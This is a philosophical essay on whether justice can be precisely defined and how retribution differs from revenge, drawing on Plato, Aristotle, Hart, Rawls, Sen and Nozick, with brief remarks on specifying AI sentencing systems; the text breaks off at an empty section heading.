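# Whether justice can be defined precisely, and what its difference from revenge means for AI decisions about punishment

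## What do justice, punishment, retribution and revenge mean?

Retribution is punishment given because a wrongdoer deserves it, and in proportion to the wrong. Revenge is harm done in return for a harm, out of resentment. Most people hold that retribution can be just and that revenge is something else, but philosophers have not agreed on a criterion that separates the two. This is now also a practical problem because some AI systems recommend or impose penalties, and whoever builds one has to write down what a good penalty is or let the system learn it from examples.

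An invented case can carry most of the vocabulary. In a quarrel, a man hits his neighbour and breaks the neighbour's jaw. The neighbour wants him to go to prison for ten years. Courts where they live usually give one to three years for such an injury. (The figures are part of the invention and describe no actual country.)

### Kinds of justice

Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens should be divided among many people who all have claims on them, by a criterion such as equality, need or desert. Corrective justice concerns one wrongdoer and one victim, and requires the wrongdoer to make good the loss he caused. Procedural justice concerns whether a decision is reached fairly, whatever the outcome. Retributive justice, the subject here, concerns giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve.

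Corrective and retributive justice are easy to confuse because both start from a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* uses a theft as its standard example of corrective justice: Bill steals Alice's computer and must give it back, even if Alice was already richer than she deserved to be. Assault fits this model badly. Aristotle thought of corrective justice as evening out a gain and a loss, but he noticed that a man who injures another has no gain to take back. The attacker can still pay for the victim's surgery and lost wages. Whether he should also go to prison is a question of retributive justice.

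The law handles the two matters separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains, the victim in a civil case decides whether to sue, and the dispute stays between the two parties. In a criminal case, the wrongdoer answers to the whole political community. So the neighbour can choose to claim his medical costs, but he can only ask for the ten years.

### Punishment

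The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014; 2020 edition) lists five elements of punishment. It must impose a hardship on the person, such as the loss of money, time or liberty, which philosophers call hard treatment. The punisher must intend that hardship. If the attacker goes to prison, his children lose a parent at home, but the court is not punishing them because it does not intend their loss. The hard treatment must also respond to something the person did or failed to do, so a government that jails people for their ethnicity is oppressing them rather than punishing them. The act it responds to should be a wrong. Finally, the hard treatment should express censure by conveying to the wrongdoer and others that the act was wrong.

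The last two elements are less central than the rest. On this account, punishing someone for a harmless act, or purely to deter and with no message of blame, is defective but still punishment. Mitchell Berman, himself a retributive theorist, rejects the censure element altogether. Censure has a larger role in the entry on legal punishment, because there condemnation distinguishes a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, which a city may issue to discourage bad parking without condemning anybody.

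That entry, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also calls the search for a precise definition of punishment "likely to prove futile". It instead describes legal punishment as something "intended to be both burdensome and reprobative", imposed on a supposed offender for a supposed crime by someone who claims the authority to do so. The five elements don't include this claim to authority. Suppose the neighbour waits a month, catches the attacker on the stairs and breaks his jaw in return. He intentionally harms the attacker in response to a wrongful act, and he may well shout his censure while he does it, so all five elements are present. If this is revenge and not punishment, the five elements alone don't explain why.

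### Desert

Desert is what a person ought to receive because of what they have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the subject, M is the treatment deserved, and B is the basis, some fact about the subject. In the invented case, S is the attacker, B is his having broken a man's jaw without justification or excuse, and M is in dispute. A fuller statement may also include who ought to provide the treatment and when.

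Philosophers distinguish desert, or what a person deserves, from entitlement, which depends on the rules in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a grandfather who leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and kind one. The law of wills entitles the vicious grandchild to the money, but he does not deserve it. Likewise, a statute may permit a judge to sentence the attacker to three years, but one can still ask whether he deserves that sentence. Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 work shaped much of this vocabulary, held that desert is prior to public institutions and independent of them. Most theorists nonetheless think the law plays some part in determining what punishment a person deserves.

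Not every fact can be a basis for deserving something. Punishing an innocent man might do great good, such as calming a riot, but it would be strange to conclude that he deserves it. One proposed explanation is that people deserve things only on the basis of facts for which they are responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports counterexamples to this as a general rule. For example, diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, though they are not responsible for having eaten it. But the usual basis for deserving punishment is culpable wrongdoing, which does include responsibility. A person who takes someone else's computer is not culpable if he honestly and reasonably believes it is his own, or if he takes it because someone has threatened to break his child's legs.

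The neighbour's fury is harder to exclude than the riot, because the attacker is responsible for causing it. Still, the fury is the victim's reaction to the blow, whereas the usual basis is what the attacker did and with what state of mind.

Writers also disagree about what M is, even before asking how much of it a wrongdoer deserves. Many assume that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Others think they deserve a loss of liberty, a life that goes less well, the feeling of guilt, or a burden that the right punisher imposes because of the wrong. Suppose the attacker falls off a ladder the next morning and breaks his own jaw. He has received some of what he deserves if he deserves suffering from any source, but none of it if he deserves punishment.

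### Retributivism and the consequentialist view

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve proportionate punishment and that this is a reason to punish them. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) states it as three principles, which come to this:

1. People who culpably commit certain kinds of wrong, above all serious crimes, morally deserve proportionate punishment.
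2. It is morally right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment, whether or not any further good comes of it.
3. No one may punish a person who does not deserve it, or punish beyond what is proportionate to the wrong.

The 2020 edition had only "intrinsically morally good" in the second principle. The newer wording also covers retributivists who think that punishing the guilty is a duty but do not think that anyone's suffering is ever good. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls it morally repugnant to claim that someone's suffering can be good.

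A thought experiment in both editions shows what the second principle adds. A judge must sentence a man for rape. An illness has left him unable to commit another violent crime, and he has enough money to live on without stealing. The judge could send him to a pleasant tropical island, on condition that he regularly poses in prison clothes for videos meant to frighten would-be offenders. Nobody would ever discover the trick, and the public would be as safe as if he had really gone to prison. Many people still feel that this sentence would be unjust, and the second principle explains that feeling, since the man would not get what he deserves.

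Anyone who accepts the second principle is a positive retributivist, for whom desert is a reason to punish. It need not be an overriding reason, and Michael Moore, one of the best-known defenders of the view, accepts that other goods can outweigh the small good of punishing a minor wrong. Negative retributivism holds that only the guilty may be punished, and never beyond proportion, but that the reason to punish them must be something other than desert. If three years is the most that the broken jaw could deserve, and six months would do everything useful that prison can do, a positive retributivist has a reason to go past six months and a negative retributivist does not.

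The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for negative retributivism. If desert sets a ceiling of three years, then the attacker presumably deserves up to three years, and saying that someone deserves something ordinarily means that there is some reason to give it to him. Yet negative retributivists deny that desert supplies any such reason. They can avoid this problem by saying instead that the attacker has forfeited part of his right not to be punished, but then it is unclear whether the part he lost would match the gravity of what he did.

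Negative retributivists usually take their reason for punishing from the consequentialist view, which holds that punishment is justified by its effects. It is meant mainly to reduce crime, in three ways. Deterrence works through fear of the penalty, either in the attacker or in other people who hear of it. Incapacitation removes the opportunity, since an attacker in prison cannot hit his neighbour. Reform changes the attacker so that he no longer wants to hit anyone or has learned to stop himself. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, regarded all punishment as an evil in itself. On this view, a penalty must do more good than harm and be the least burdensome way of doing that good. The harm includes what the prisoner's family and the taxpayer lose.

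The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart combined the two approaches. In his account, prevention is the reason for having an institution of punishment at all, and separate principles of justice forbid punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty too harshly.

A strict consequentialist would also count the satisfaction the neighbour would get from a ten-year sentence as a benefit, though probably a small one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that punishment may satisfy people who want to see wrongdoers suffer, and that this may prevent private revenge. For a retributivist, the neighbour's satisfaction has no bearing on what the attacker deserves.

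### Revenge

"Vengeance" is a synonym for revenge in most writing on the subject. Several philosophers would add to or dispute the definition of revenge given at the start, which is harm done in return for a harm and out of resentment of it. One difficulty is that a single act can be both revenge and retribution, because revenge, so defined, depends on a motive, while retribution depends on a ground (desert) and a measure (proportion). Suppose the judge gives the attacker the two years he deserves, but has loathed him since school and enjoys sentencing him. The sentence could pass as retribution because of its ground and measure, but the judge's motive makes it look a good deal like revenge, even though the attacker harmed somebody else.

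### What "precise" can mean

A person who asks for a precise definition of justice may want any of three things.

One kind of precise definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions for using the word, which every just punishment meets and no unjust one does. Few ordinary words have such conditions. H. L. A. Hart, in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), observed that a man with a shining scalp is clearly bald and a man with a thick mop clearly is not, but that people could argue endlessly about a man with a fringe. A case can also be doubtful because it lacks one of several features that a clear case combines. Hart's example was whether a flying boat is a "vessel". The neighbour on the stairs is a doubtful case of this kind, because what the neighbour does has every element of punishment except authority.

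Another kind of precise definition is a procedure that decides every case. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave the example of dividing a cake: whoever cuts it takes the last slice, so they have a reason to cut equally. He called this perfect procedural justice, because the procedure guarantees a result that meets an independent standard, equal slices. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, that the guilty be convicted and the innocent acquitted, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails to meet it. A procedure can also decide every case and still give unjust answers. A coin toss can decide any case, and it is enough for choosing which team starts a match, since neither team has a prior claim to start, but it would be an unjust way to sentence people.

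The third is a measure that yields a number. The neighbour says ten years, the courts say one to three, and with a measure of desert we could tell who is closer to the sentence the offender deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that numbers can sometimes represent how strongly a person deserves something, but that the choice of numbering system is to some extent arbitrary. Even with a good scale of that sort, we would still need a way to convert strength of desert into years of prison.

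"A punishment is just if and only if the wrongdoer deserves it" has the form of necessary and sufficient conditions, but it doesn't give a judge a procedure for sentencing or a number of years. A court could have both without any account of justice, for example if it sentenced everyone who breaks someone's jaw to exactly two years.

### Four terms from AI design

Suppose a court commissions an AI system to recommend sentences. Its objective is what its developers build or train it to achieve, such as the fewest new assaults over the next five years or the closest match to judges' past sentences. A decision rule assigns an action to each case, for example two years for a broken bone and three if the attacker used a weapon. Developers may write the rule by hand, or it may result from training. A specification describes the system's intended behavior precisely enough for people to build and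 test it. This system's specification must include a procedure, because the program must return something for every case. It must also include a number, because the program returns a prison term, but the program will run without necessary and sufficient conditions for the word "just".

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. If the court cares about new assaults, the developers can't count them all, because many victims never report them. The developers may count arrests instead. But arrests can also rise when the police patrol a street more often, even if the people who live there behave as before. A system that learned from arrests could then recommend longer sentences for men from that street.

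## Can justice be defined precisely?

Philosophers have proposed definitions of justice for about 2,400 years, and none has won general agreement. Some give a plainly wrong answer in at least one case. Many more sound right only because they contain a word, such as "due", that each reader interprets differently. But a few modern definitions are clear enough to apply, and people who reject them do so because they think the answers are wrong. A court could use a clear definition even if half the country thought it mistaken, but not one too vague to settle what should happen to a man who broke his neighbour's jaw.

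### Paying debts and harming enemies

In Plato's *Republic*, a rich old man named Cephalus says the best thing about money is that its owner need not die in debt to gods or men. Socrates turns this into a definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one owes. He then imagines a friend who leaves his weapons with you while sane and asks for them back after losing his mind. You owe him the weapons, but nobody in the conversation thinks you should return them. One such case refutes a definition meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions. It matters much less to a rule of thumb, because people should usually return what they borrow.

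Cephalus's son Polemarchus says that we owe people whatever is fitting for them, which means good for friends and evil for enemies. Socrates points out that people often misjudge others, so someone following this rule would sometimes harm good people he had mistaken for enemies. Polemarchus amends the rule to cover only friends who really are good and enemies who really are bad. Many people would still accept the amended rule if "enemies" were changed to "wrongdoers".

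Socrates then objects to harming anyone at all. Harming a horse, he argues, makes it worse in the qualities that make a good horse, so harming a man makes him worse in the quality proper to a man, which is justice. But a just man can't use justice to make people unjust, any more than a musician can use music to make people unmusical, so he concludes that a just man harms nobody.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that injuring a man makes him less just. A broken leg makes a horse worse at running, but a fine or a broken jaw may leave a man's character unchanged. If harming someone means corrupting him, the argument rules out a prison that turns a man who once lost his temper into a habitual brawler, but not a punishment that hurts him without making him a worse person. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that just punishment makes the wrongdoer better.

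Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, then loses patience and demands "clearness and accuracy". He defines justice as the interest of the stronger, since the rulers of each city make laws for their own benefit and call obedience just. This is fairly precise, because anyone can find out what is just in a city by looking up its laws. Socrates replies that rulers are sometimes wrong about their own interest, and obeying them then harms the stronger. Thrasymachus's account also leaves no way to call a law unjust, though people often do. These problems come from what the definition implies, so making it clearer would not solve them.

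### Each doing one's own work

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato reaches his own definition of justice by describing an ideal city. Since the city is good, it must be wise, brave, self-controlled and just. Socrates finds its wisdom in the rulers, its courage in the soldiers, and its self-control in the agreement of all classes about who should rule. The remaining virtue must be justice, and he identifies it with the principle on which he founded the city, that each person does the one job that suits his nature and doesn't meddle in the work of others. He says a carpenter and a cobbler could exchange jobs without much damage, but a craftsman who forces his way into the army, or a soldier who forces his way into government, would ruin the city. Plato then applies the definition to a single person, who is just when reason, spirit and appetite each do their own work.

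Finding justice by elimination works only if the list of virtues is complete and Socrates is right about the other three. In a note to his 1930s translation, Paul Shorey says Plato knew this method proved nothing and used it only to set out what he already assumed.

Plato connects the definition with courts by saying that judges should aim to ensure that nobody holds what belongs to another or loses what is his own. The neighbour's jaw was his own, but the attacker can't give it back, and a judge can't tell from the phrase "one's own" whether two years of the attacker's life are still his. Socrates warns that his current method will never give a full understanding of the matter, which requires a longer and harder one.

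### Aristotle's proportions

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that "just" is ambiguous. People overlook this because its two meanings are close, unlike those of the Greek word *kleis*, which means both a collarbone and a door key. In one sense, a just man is law-abiding, and justice covers the whole of virtue towards other people. In the other, he is fair and takes no more than his share. Aristotle offers formulas only for this second sense.

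His formula for dividing goods has four terms, two people and two shares, and the ratio between the shares must equal the ratio between the people:

merit of A / merit of B = share of A / share of B

If A and B divide 90 coins in proportion to merit, and A's merit is twice B's, A gets 60 and B gets 30. The arithmetic is precise, but Aristotle adds that although everyone wants awards to follow merit, they don't all mean the same thing by it. Democrats mean free status, supporters of oligarchy mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean excellence. If A and B are both free men and A is eight times as rich, a democrat applying the rule correctly gives them 45 coins each, while an oligarch applying it just as correctly gives A 80 and B 10.

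In *Politics*, Aristotle partly explains how to choose between kinds of merit. If every superiority counted, he says, tall men would have a better claim to public office. He argues that the best flutes should go to the best players, not the best born, because good birth does not improve anyone's playing. A thing's purpose therefore helps show which merits are relevant to receiving it. This is harder to apply to prison than to flutes, because people disagree about what prison is for. A consequentialist will ask how likely the attacker is to hit someone again, while a retributivist will ask how culpable he was.

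For wrongs between individuals, Aristotle uses subtraction instead of ratios. The judge ignores whether either party is a good man and treats them as equals. If each began with 10 coins and one stole 3 from the other, they now have 13 and 7, and the judge moves 3 back. An assault produces no gain to move back, so Aristotle has the judge estimate the victim's suffering and treat that as the gain. This estimate is harder than the subtraction, and Aristotle gives no method for making it.

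He also rejects the simplest substitute, the Pythagorean rule that a wrongdoer should suffer what he did. Aristotle says that if an official wounds someone, nobody should wound the official in return, and that a man who wounds an official deserves more than a wound. The rule also ignores the great difference between voluntary and involuntary acts. So Aristotle would not have thought that breaking the attacker's jaw was necessarily just, but he doesn't say what the punishment should be instead.

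### To each his due

Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law, opens by defining justice as "the constant and perpetual wish to render every one his due". This widely quoted definition describes a settled disposition in a person, so it applies only indirectly to a criminal sentence. A just sentence would be one that a person with that disposition would give, and that person must already know what is due.

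The same book shows how little the definition rules out. Two chapters later, it divides all human beings into free people and slaves, and it accepts slavery as an institution of the law common to all nations, even while calling it contrary to natural right. It then reports that slaves of Julius Sabinus fled from him and took refuge at a statue of the emperor. The emperor Antoninus Pius replied that masters must keep their power over their slaves and that no man should lose his just right, but that the governor should sell these slaves if Sabinus had treated them too harshly. Under the emperor's rule, the master received the price as his due, and the slaves got a new owner. A modern reader who thinks Sabinus owed them their freedom can accept Justinian's definition without changing a word.

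The jurist Hans Kelsen, in *What Is Justice?* (1953), concluded that the formula is empty and could justify any social order. The political theorist George Sabine's more modern-sounding formula has a similar gap. It describes justice as an equivalence of burdens and advantages in a relationship that rules define. Leys, in *Justice and Equality*, observes that this contains "an x, a blank", which stands for the specific rules. Sabine would fill the blank by investigating the facts of each situation, but in Rome that investigation would have turned up the rules of slavery.

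### Treating like cases alike

Many writers offer "treat like cases alike" as the undeniable core of justice. Suppose the court sentencing the man who hit his neighbour gave another man two years last year for breaking a stranger's jaw outside a bar. That man was sober and had an earlier conviction for assault, and his victim was back at work within two weeks. The man who hit his neighbour was drunk and has no record, and the neighbour could not work for three months. To apply the principle, the court has to decide whether these differences matter enough to make the cases unlike.

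The two cases are alike if only the injury counts, and then the second man should also get two years. If previous convictions count, he should get less. If the victim's lost work counts, he should get more. Drink is even harder to weigh, because some people think it excuses a man a little and others think it makes the offence more serious. Nearly everyone would say it is irrelevant that the two men live on different streets, but that judgment depends on a view about what matters in punishment, and the maxim "treat like cases alike" doesn't contain one.

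Anthony de Jasay, in *To Each His Own, To Each the Same*, puts equal treatment as a function in the mathematical sense, with a person's share depending on one or more variables. For sentencing it would look like this:

sentence = f(injury, record, intention, ...)

"Treat like cases alike" requires only that the same inputs always give the same sentence. Ten years in prison for every broken jaw satisfies it, and so does one day. If the list of inputs is long enough to include names and dates, no two cases are alike, and any set of sentences will satisfy the rule.

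Hart makes the same point later in *The Concept of Law*, where he compares "just" with "tall". A tall child may be shorter than a short man, because "tall" has a constant part (above the usual height) and a part that varies with the kind of thing described. The constant part of justice is the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which can't guide conduct until someone adds a standard of relevant likeness. Heller (1987) argues in *Beyond Justice* that later theorists have taken this maxim, often credited to Aristotle, out of its context. She says he never believed that any two people could be equals. If she is right, the maxim can only mean equality in some respect, which someone has to choose.

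Peter Westen, a legal scholar, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that once we have a rule for who should receive what, the demand for equality adds nothing, because following the rule already treats like cases alike. An example in Encyclopedia.com's entry *Justice* (2018) tells against him. Many different tax codes might each be just, but a state that applied a mild one to some households and a heavier one to others would treat the second group unjustly. The same goes for sentencing. Perhaps any term from one to three years would be acceptable for a broken jaw. A judge who gave one year to tall men and three to short men would still wrong the short men, even though nobody could object to a three-year sentence taken alone. So the maxim does add something, but only after we have decided that height is irrelevant. (Statistical definitions of fairness conflict with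 one another for a related reason, since each requires a different quantity to be equal.)

### Four explanations of the failure

Hart's idea of open texture explains some of the difficulty. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. They can decide about bicycles when the question comes up, but other unforeseen cases will follow.

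Aristotle says that laws are general, but that some matters do not allow a general statement that is always correct. When such a case arises, he thinks the judge should correct the law by deciding as the legislator would have if he had been present. He compares this to the flexible lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

These arguments show that no finite rule written in advance will fit every case, but not that the awkward cases lack a right answer. Aristotle clearly thinks they have one, since otherwise the judge would have no standard for correcting the law. Open texture also doesn't explain the disagreement about the broken jaw. The neighbour thinks ten years is clearly a just sentence and the courts where he lives think it is clearly too much, so neither regards it as a borderline case.

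Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a different explanation in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He argued that no single feature is common to board games, card games, ball games and solitaire. They have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, some of whom share a build and others an eye colour. "Just" may well be a word of this kind, with no single feature common to a just man, a just war and a just sentence. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists four sorts of things that people call just or unjust: persons and groups, their conduct, social rules, and states of affairs.

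Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw sharp lines. Someone may define a pace as 75 centimetres, which is useful for some purposes, though people measured in paces perfectly well before. Similarly, a legislature could define "just sentence" without defining "just war". But Wittgenstein was much less hopeful about finding a sharp definition that matches what people already mean. He compared it to drawing a sharp picture of a blurred one. If the colours in the original run into each other, a circle fits no better than a rectangle. He said that anyone looking for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this position.

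The Encyclopedia.com entry, for example, proposes that a wrong is unjust only if it comes with a false claim to be moral. By this test, the neighbour who breaks the attacker's jaw on the stairs commits an injustice only if he falsely calls it deserved punishment. Otherwise, his act is wrong but not unjust. This definition is reasonably precise, but most people don't use the word this way, and the entry says that its proposals depart from current understandings of it.

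Of the four explanations, Wittgenstein's comes nearest to showing that precision is impossible. But it rules out only a precise definition that also matches ordinary usage. People can still adopt a precise definition for a particular purpose, as long as they don't claim it is what everyone already meant by the word.

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain why people disagree about what justice is. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagined a championship in which each team has its own style of play, and the title goes to the team that supporters judge to play best, regardless of how many games it wins. Each group of supporters has good reasons for its view of what playing well means, and no argument can force the others to give up theirs. He thought art, democracy and social justice were similar. Such concepts express approval, they have several parts that people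 can weigh differently, and those who use them know that others dispute their use.

Gallie also required an original model that every side accepts as a genuine example of the concept. Without one, the parties might be talking about different things. Justice has no obvious model of this sort. Even if Gallie is right that the dispute is permanent, each side may have an exact standard of its own, so the lack of agreement doesn't rule out a precise definition.

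Parts of the dispute over justice can also end. The Encyclopedia.com entry uses another of Wittgenstein's images, a river whose bed slowly shifts, to suggest that a once disputed claim about justice can gain such wide acceptance that it becomes part of the word's meaning. Slavery seems to be an example. Justinian's lawyers could define justice and set out the law of slavery in the same book. If a writer called slavery just today, readers would wonder whether he understood the word.

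In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls explained how people can share the word "justice" and still disagree about what is just. He distinguished the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it, and credited the idea to Hart. Under the concept, institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when they strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception is a set of principles that specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. People with different conceptions can agree on the concept because it leaves "arbitrary" and "proper" open.

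Distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it helps to sort out what a given argument is about. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry, people may disagree over whether something is just because they give the word different meanings, hold different conceptions of justice, or believe different facts. The entry uses an example from Immanuel Kant, in which a society is about to dissolve itself while one convicted murderer is still in its jail. Kant thought it would be unjust to let him go. Someone who disagrees may understand the word and the facts as Kant did but hold a different conception of justice. The neighbour and the court also differ in their conceptions if both know how hard the blow was and neither will accept the other's view of what it deserves. On Rawls's account, then, the concept is bound to be vague, but a conception can be as precise as its author can make it.

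### Precise definitions that people reject

Rawls's own conception is a good test of that. His first principle gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can have together. His second permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first principle takes priority, so a society may not give up a basic liberty to raise incomes.

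Utilitarians would instead choose whatever produces the greatest total welfare. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size and, for simplicity, one number measures both a group's welfare and its share of the goods that Rawls cares about. One economic system gives the groups 10, 11 and 12, and another gives them 6, 15 and 24. Both theories are precise enough to choose between these systems, but they choose differently. A utilitarian picks the second because its total is 45 rather than 33. If basic liberties and opportunities are the same in both, Rawls picks the first because its worst-off group has 10 rather than 6.

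The utilitarian criterion can also set the length of a sentence in years. Suppose each year that the attacker spends in prison reduces the welfare of the attacker, his family and the taxpayer by a total of 10 units. His first year prevents 30 units of harm to other people, his second prevents 12, and his third would prevent 4. The best sentence is two years, because a third year would do more harm than it prevented. The same rule would decide every other case, given the facts.

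Nobody knows the number of assaults prevented by a second year in prison nearly as accurately as this example assumes, and some economists deny that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Rawls has a measurement problem too, because the goods he counts, such as income and authority, must be weighted before anyone can say who is worst off. His principles also give little guidance on the broken jaw, because he designed them for a society whose members comply with just rules and left punishment to another part of the theory.

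But better measurement would not end the argument. If ten-year sentences for breaking someone's jaw deterred so many fights that the total benefit was enormous, a utilitarian would have to approve of them. Many people would still call the sentences unjust, even if they fully understood the utilitarian's reasoning. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some people want an eye for an eye, others want punishment to match moral guilt, and others think it should be just enough to deter. Because all of them appeal to justice, he concluded that only social utility could decide between them. The first two groups would reply that utility is the third group's standard, and it is hard to see what neutral argument Mill could give them.

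### Ranking injustices without a definition

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can do without a definition of perfect justice, just as we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing what perfect justice is might not even help us compare imperfect arrangements. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. Likewise, an imperfect arrangement that closely resembles the ideal may be worse than one that resembles it less.

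In Sen's own story, three children each claim a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks each has a serious claim, and that reasonable and impartial people may never agree on who should get it. But people with different principles often agree that one thing is worse than another. A utilitarian, a retributivist and a follower of Rawls could each explain why jailing the wrong man for the broken jaw is worse than giving the right man two years.

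The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), objects that comparisons of this kind can mislead. A reform may make a society slightly more just now but block a much better arrangement later. So some idea of the ideal is useful to people planning a long series of reforms. The objection is weaker for a judge choosing one person's sentence.

Sen's proposal poses a different difficulty for a judge, because it accepts that a ranking may be incomplete, with some pairs of options left unranked because reasonable people order them differently. Most people would rank two years in prison for the broken jaw above either thirty years or an afternoon in the cells, but they would disagree about whether two years is better than three, and the judge still has to choose one.

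## Which features are said to separate retribution from revenge?

Someone who objects to a ten-year sentence for a broken jaw may say that it would be revenge and not justice. To make that objection, he needs some way of recognising revenge. Later writers keep returning to a list by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who drew five distinctions in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981):

1. Retribution answers a wrong, while revenge may answer any injury, harm or slight.
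2. Retribution has an internal limit, set by the seriousness of the wrong. Revenge has none, though an avenger may hold back for outside reasons.
3. Revenge is personal. The avenger acts because of what someone did to him, his father or his group, while a person who exacts retribution needs no tie to the victim.
4. Revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering. Retribution involves either no particular emotion or pleasure at justice being done.
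5. Retribution commits the punisher to general principles that call for punishment in similar cases. An avenger need not avenge every similar act, even when he is the victim each time.

Commentators disagree about how sharply Nozick meant to separate retribution from revenge. Levy, in *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (2014), treats him as perhaps the most prominent defender of the view that punishment has little to do with revenge. Walker, in *Nozick's Revenge* (1995), says that most retributivists try to distance themselves from vengeance but that Nozick stresses the analogy. Both descriptions are partly right, because Nozick distinguished the two but also thought that avengers and punishers both want the offender to know why he is suffering.

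A feature is necessary to revenge if every act of revenge has it, and sufficient if nothing else does. Nozick's wording implies that several of the features he lists are not necessary. He says that revenge *may* answer a slight, *need* not set a limit and *need* not be general. His list therefore allows for an avenger who answers a real wrong, in proportion and on principle. The personal tie and the pleasure are the only features he says revenge always has.

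### Wrongs and slights

Revenge can answer a real wrong, as when the neighbour breaks his attacker's jaw on the stairs. It is less clear whether someone can take revenge for an act that he himself doesn't think was wrong. Stainton (2006), in *Revenge*, imagines a convict who wants to get even by hurting the judge who sentenced him, even though he admits that the judge was fair and the result was right. *Shall We Not Revenge*, an essay in a student ethics journal, describes a man who thinks he is entitled to bully his co-workers and feels injured when one of them rightly criticises him. Unlike the convict, he believes, mistakenly, that someone has wronged him. Nozick's phrase "need not be for a wrong" covers both men.

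Barton (1996), in *Revenge and Victim Justice*, argues that retribution doesn't always answer a wrong either. His example is a ruler who orders the slaughter of all boys under two and the death of anyone who hinders it. Two parents hide their son, and the authorities execute them as repayment for their defiance. The parents acted well, but Barton thinks that their execution is still retribution, only unjust. (He also cites Australian press reports in which police informers feared "retribution". Those count for less, since people often use the word loosely for any reprisal.)

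Nozick's best reply is that the executioners must at least regard the defiance as a wrong. If they do, they are trying to give the parents what they deserve, though they are badly mistaken about what that is. Otherwise, they are only protecting the ruler's power. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it makes this distinguishing feature depend on what the punisher believes, and the bully who hits back at his critic also believes he is responding to a wrong.

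### Limits

Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, uses the Laurel and Hardy film *Tit for Tat* to show that people call repayment "revenge" even when it is pedantically exact. In the film, two shopkeepers take turns damaging each other's goods and premises. Barton adds that societies that rely on private revenge generally have clear limits on it, and that an avenger who exceeds them can expect his community to make his life very uncomfortable.

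Nozick can reply to Barton that an avenger who stops because his community would shun him has stopped for an outside reason, just as he might stop for fear of prison. The shopkeepers are harder to explain this way, because each of them seems to be trying to match the damage. Stainton imagines someone who answers a tiny scratch on his car by getting the culprit fired, breaking up his family, having his dog run over by a bus and burning down his house. He finds something odd about calling this "getting even", though he thinks competent speakers would still accept it. So revenge can be wildly disproportionate, but some avengers base their limit on the injury itself, which makes that limit as internal as a judge's.

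The lack of a limit isn't enough to make a punishment revenge either. A city that hangs pickpockets only to deter other thieves ignores how serious the theft was, but nobody there has to be taking revenge. Barton also cites excessive court punishments, such as stoning for adultery, which he counts as unjust retribution. Nozick can reply that a judge who imposes such a sentence because he thinks it is deserved accepts a limit, unlike an avenger who recognises none, but has misjudged where it lies.

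### Personal ties

This is the only one of the five distinctions that Barton accepts, and he uses it to define revenge as personal retribution. In his view, an avenger identifies more closely with the victim than with the offender, and acts partly for that reason. By this test, a mother who punishes her son for hitting his sister isn't taking revenge, because she is equally close to both children.

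Levy objects that a crime injures society as well as the victim, so a state that punishes a criminal is also responding to an injury to itself. Barton had already replied to Andrew Oldenquist, a philosopher who made the same argument. He says that court officials usually have no closer tie to the victim than to the offender, and that they act because it is their job. He thinks calling their work society's revenge is a metaphor. Levy also suggests that the state acts as the victim's avenging agent. But Stainton discusses a man who is paid to harm someone's enemy, and says that the client seeks revenge while the hired man seeks payment. So even if Levy is right about the state's role, it would be the victim, not the judge, who got revenge through the court.

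A stranger's retaliation is harder to classify. Suppose a woman in another city, with no previous tie to the neighbour, reads about his broken jaw, is furious on his behalf, and travels across the country to break the attacker's jaw. Barton would class her as a vigilante unless she identifies with the neighbour. Under Rosebury's definition, discussed below, she is an avenger because she resents the injury. Barton could say that her fury shows she identifies with him. But if resentment is enough to create the tie, it is hard to see what requiring a tie adds to requiring resentment.

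Stainton and Barton also differ, without either misusing the word, on whether a personal tie is enough to make an act revenge. Suppose the neighbour feels no anger, but believes strongly that actions should receive their due reward and breaks the attacker's jaw because he thinks a broken jaw is due. Stainton holds that he is not seeking revenge and may be pursuing retributive justice. Barton says only that anger and resentment *typically* accompany revenge, so he can count the calm neighbour as an avenger.

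### Pleasure in suffering

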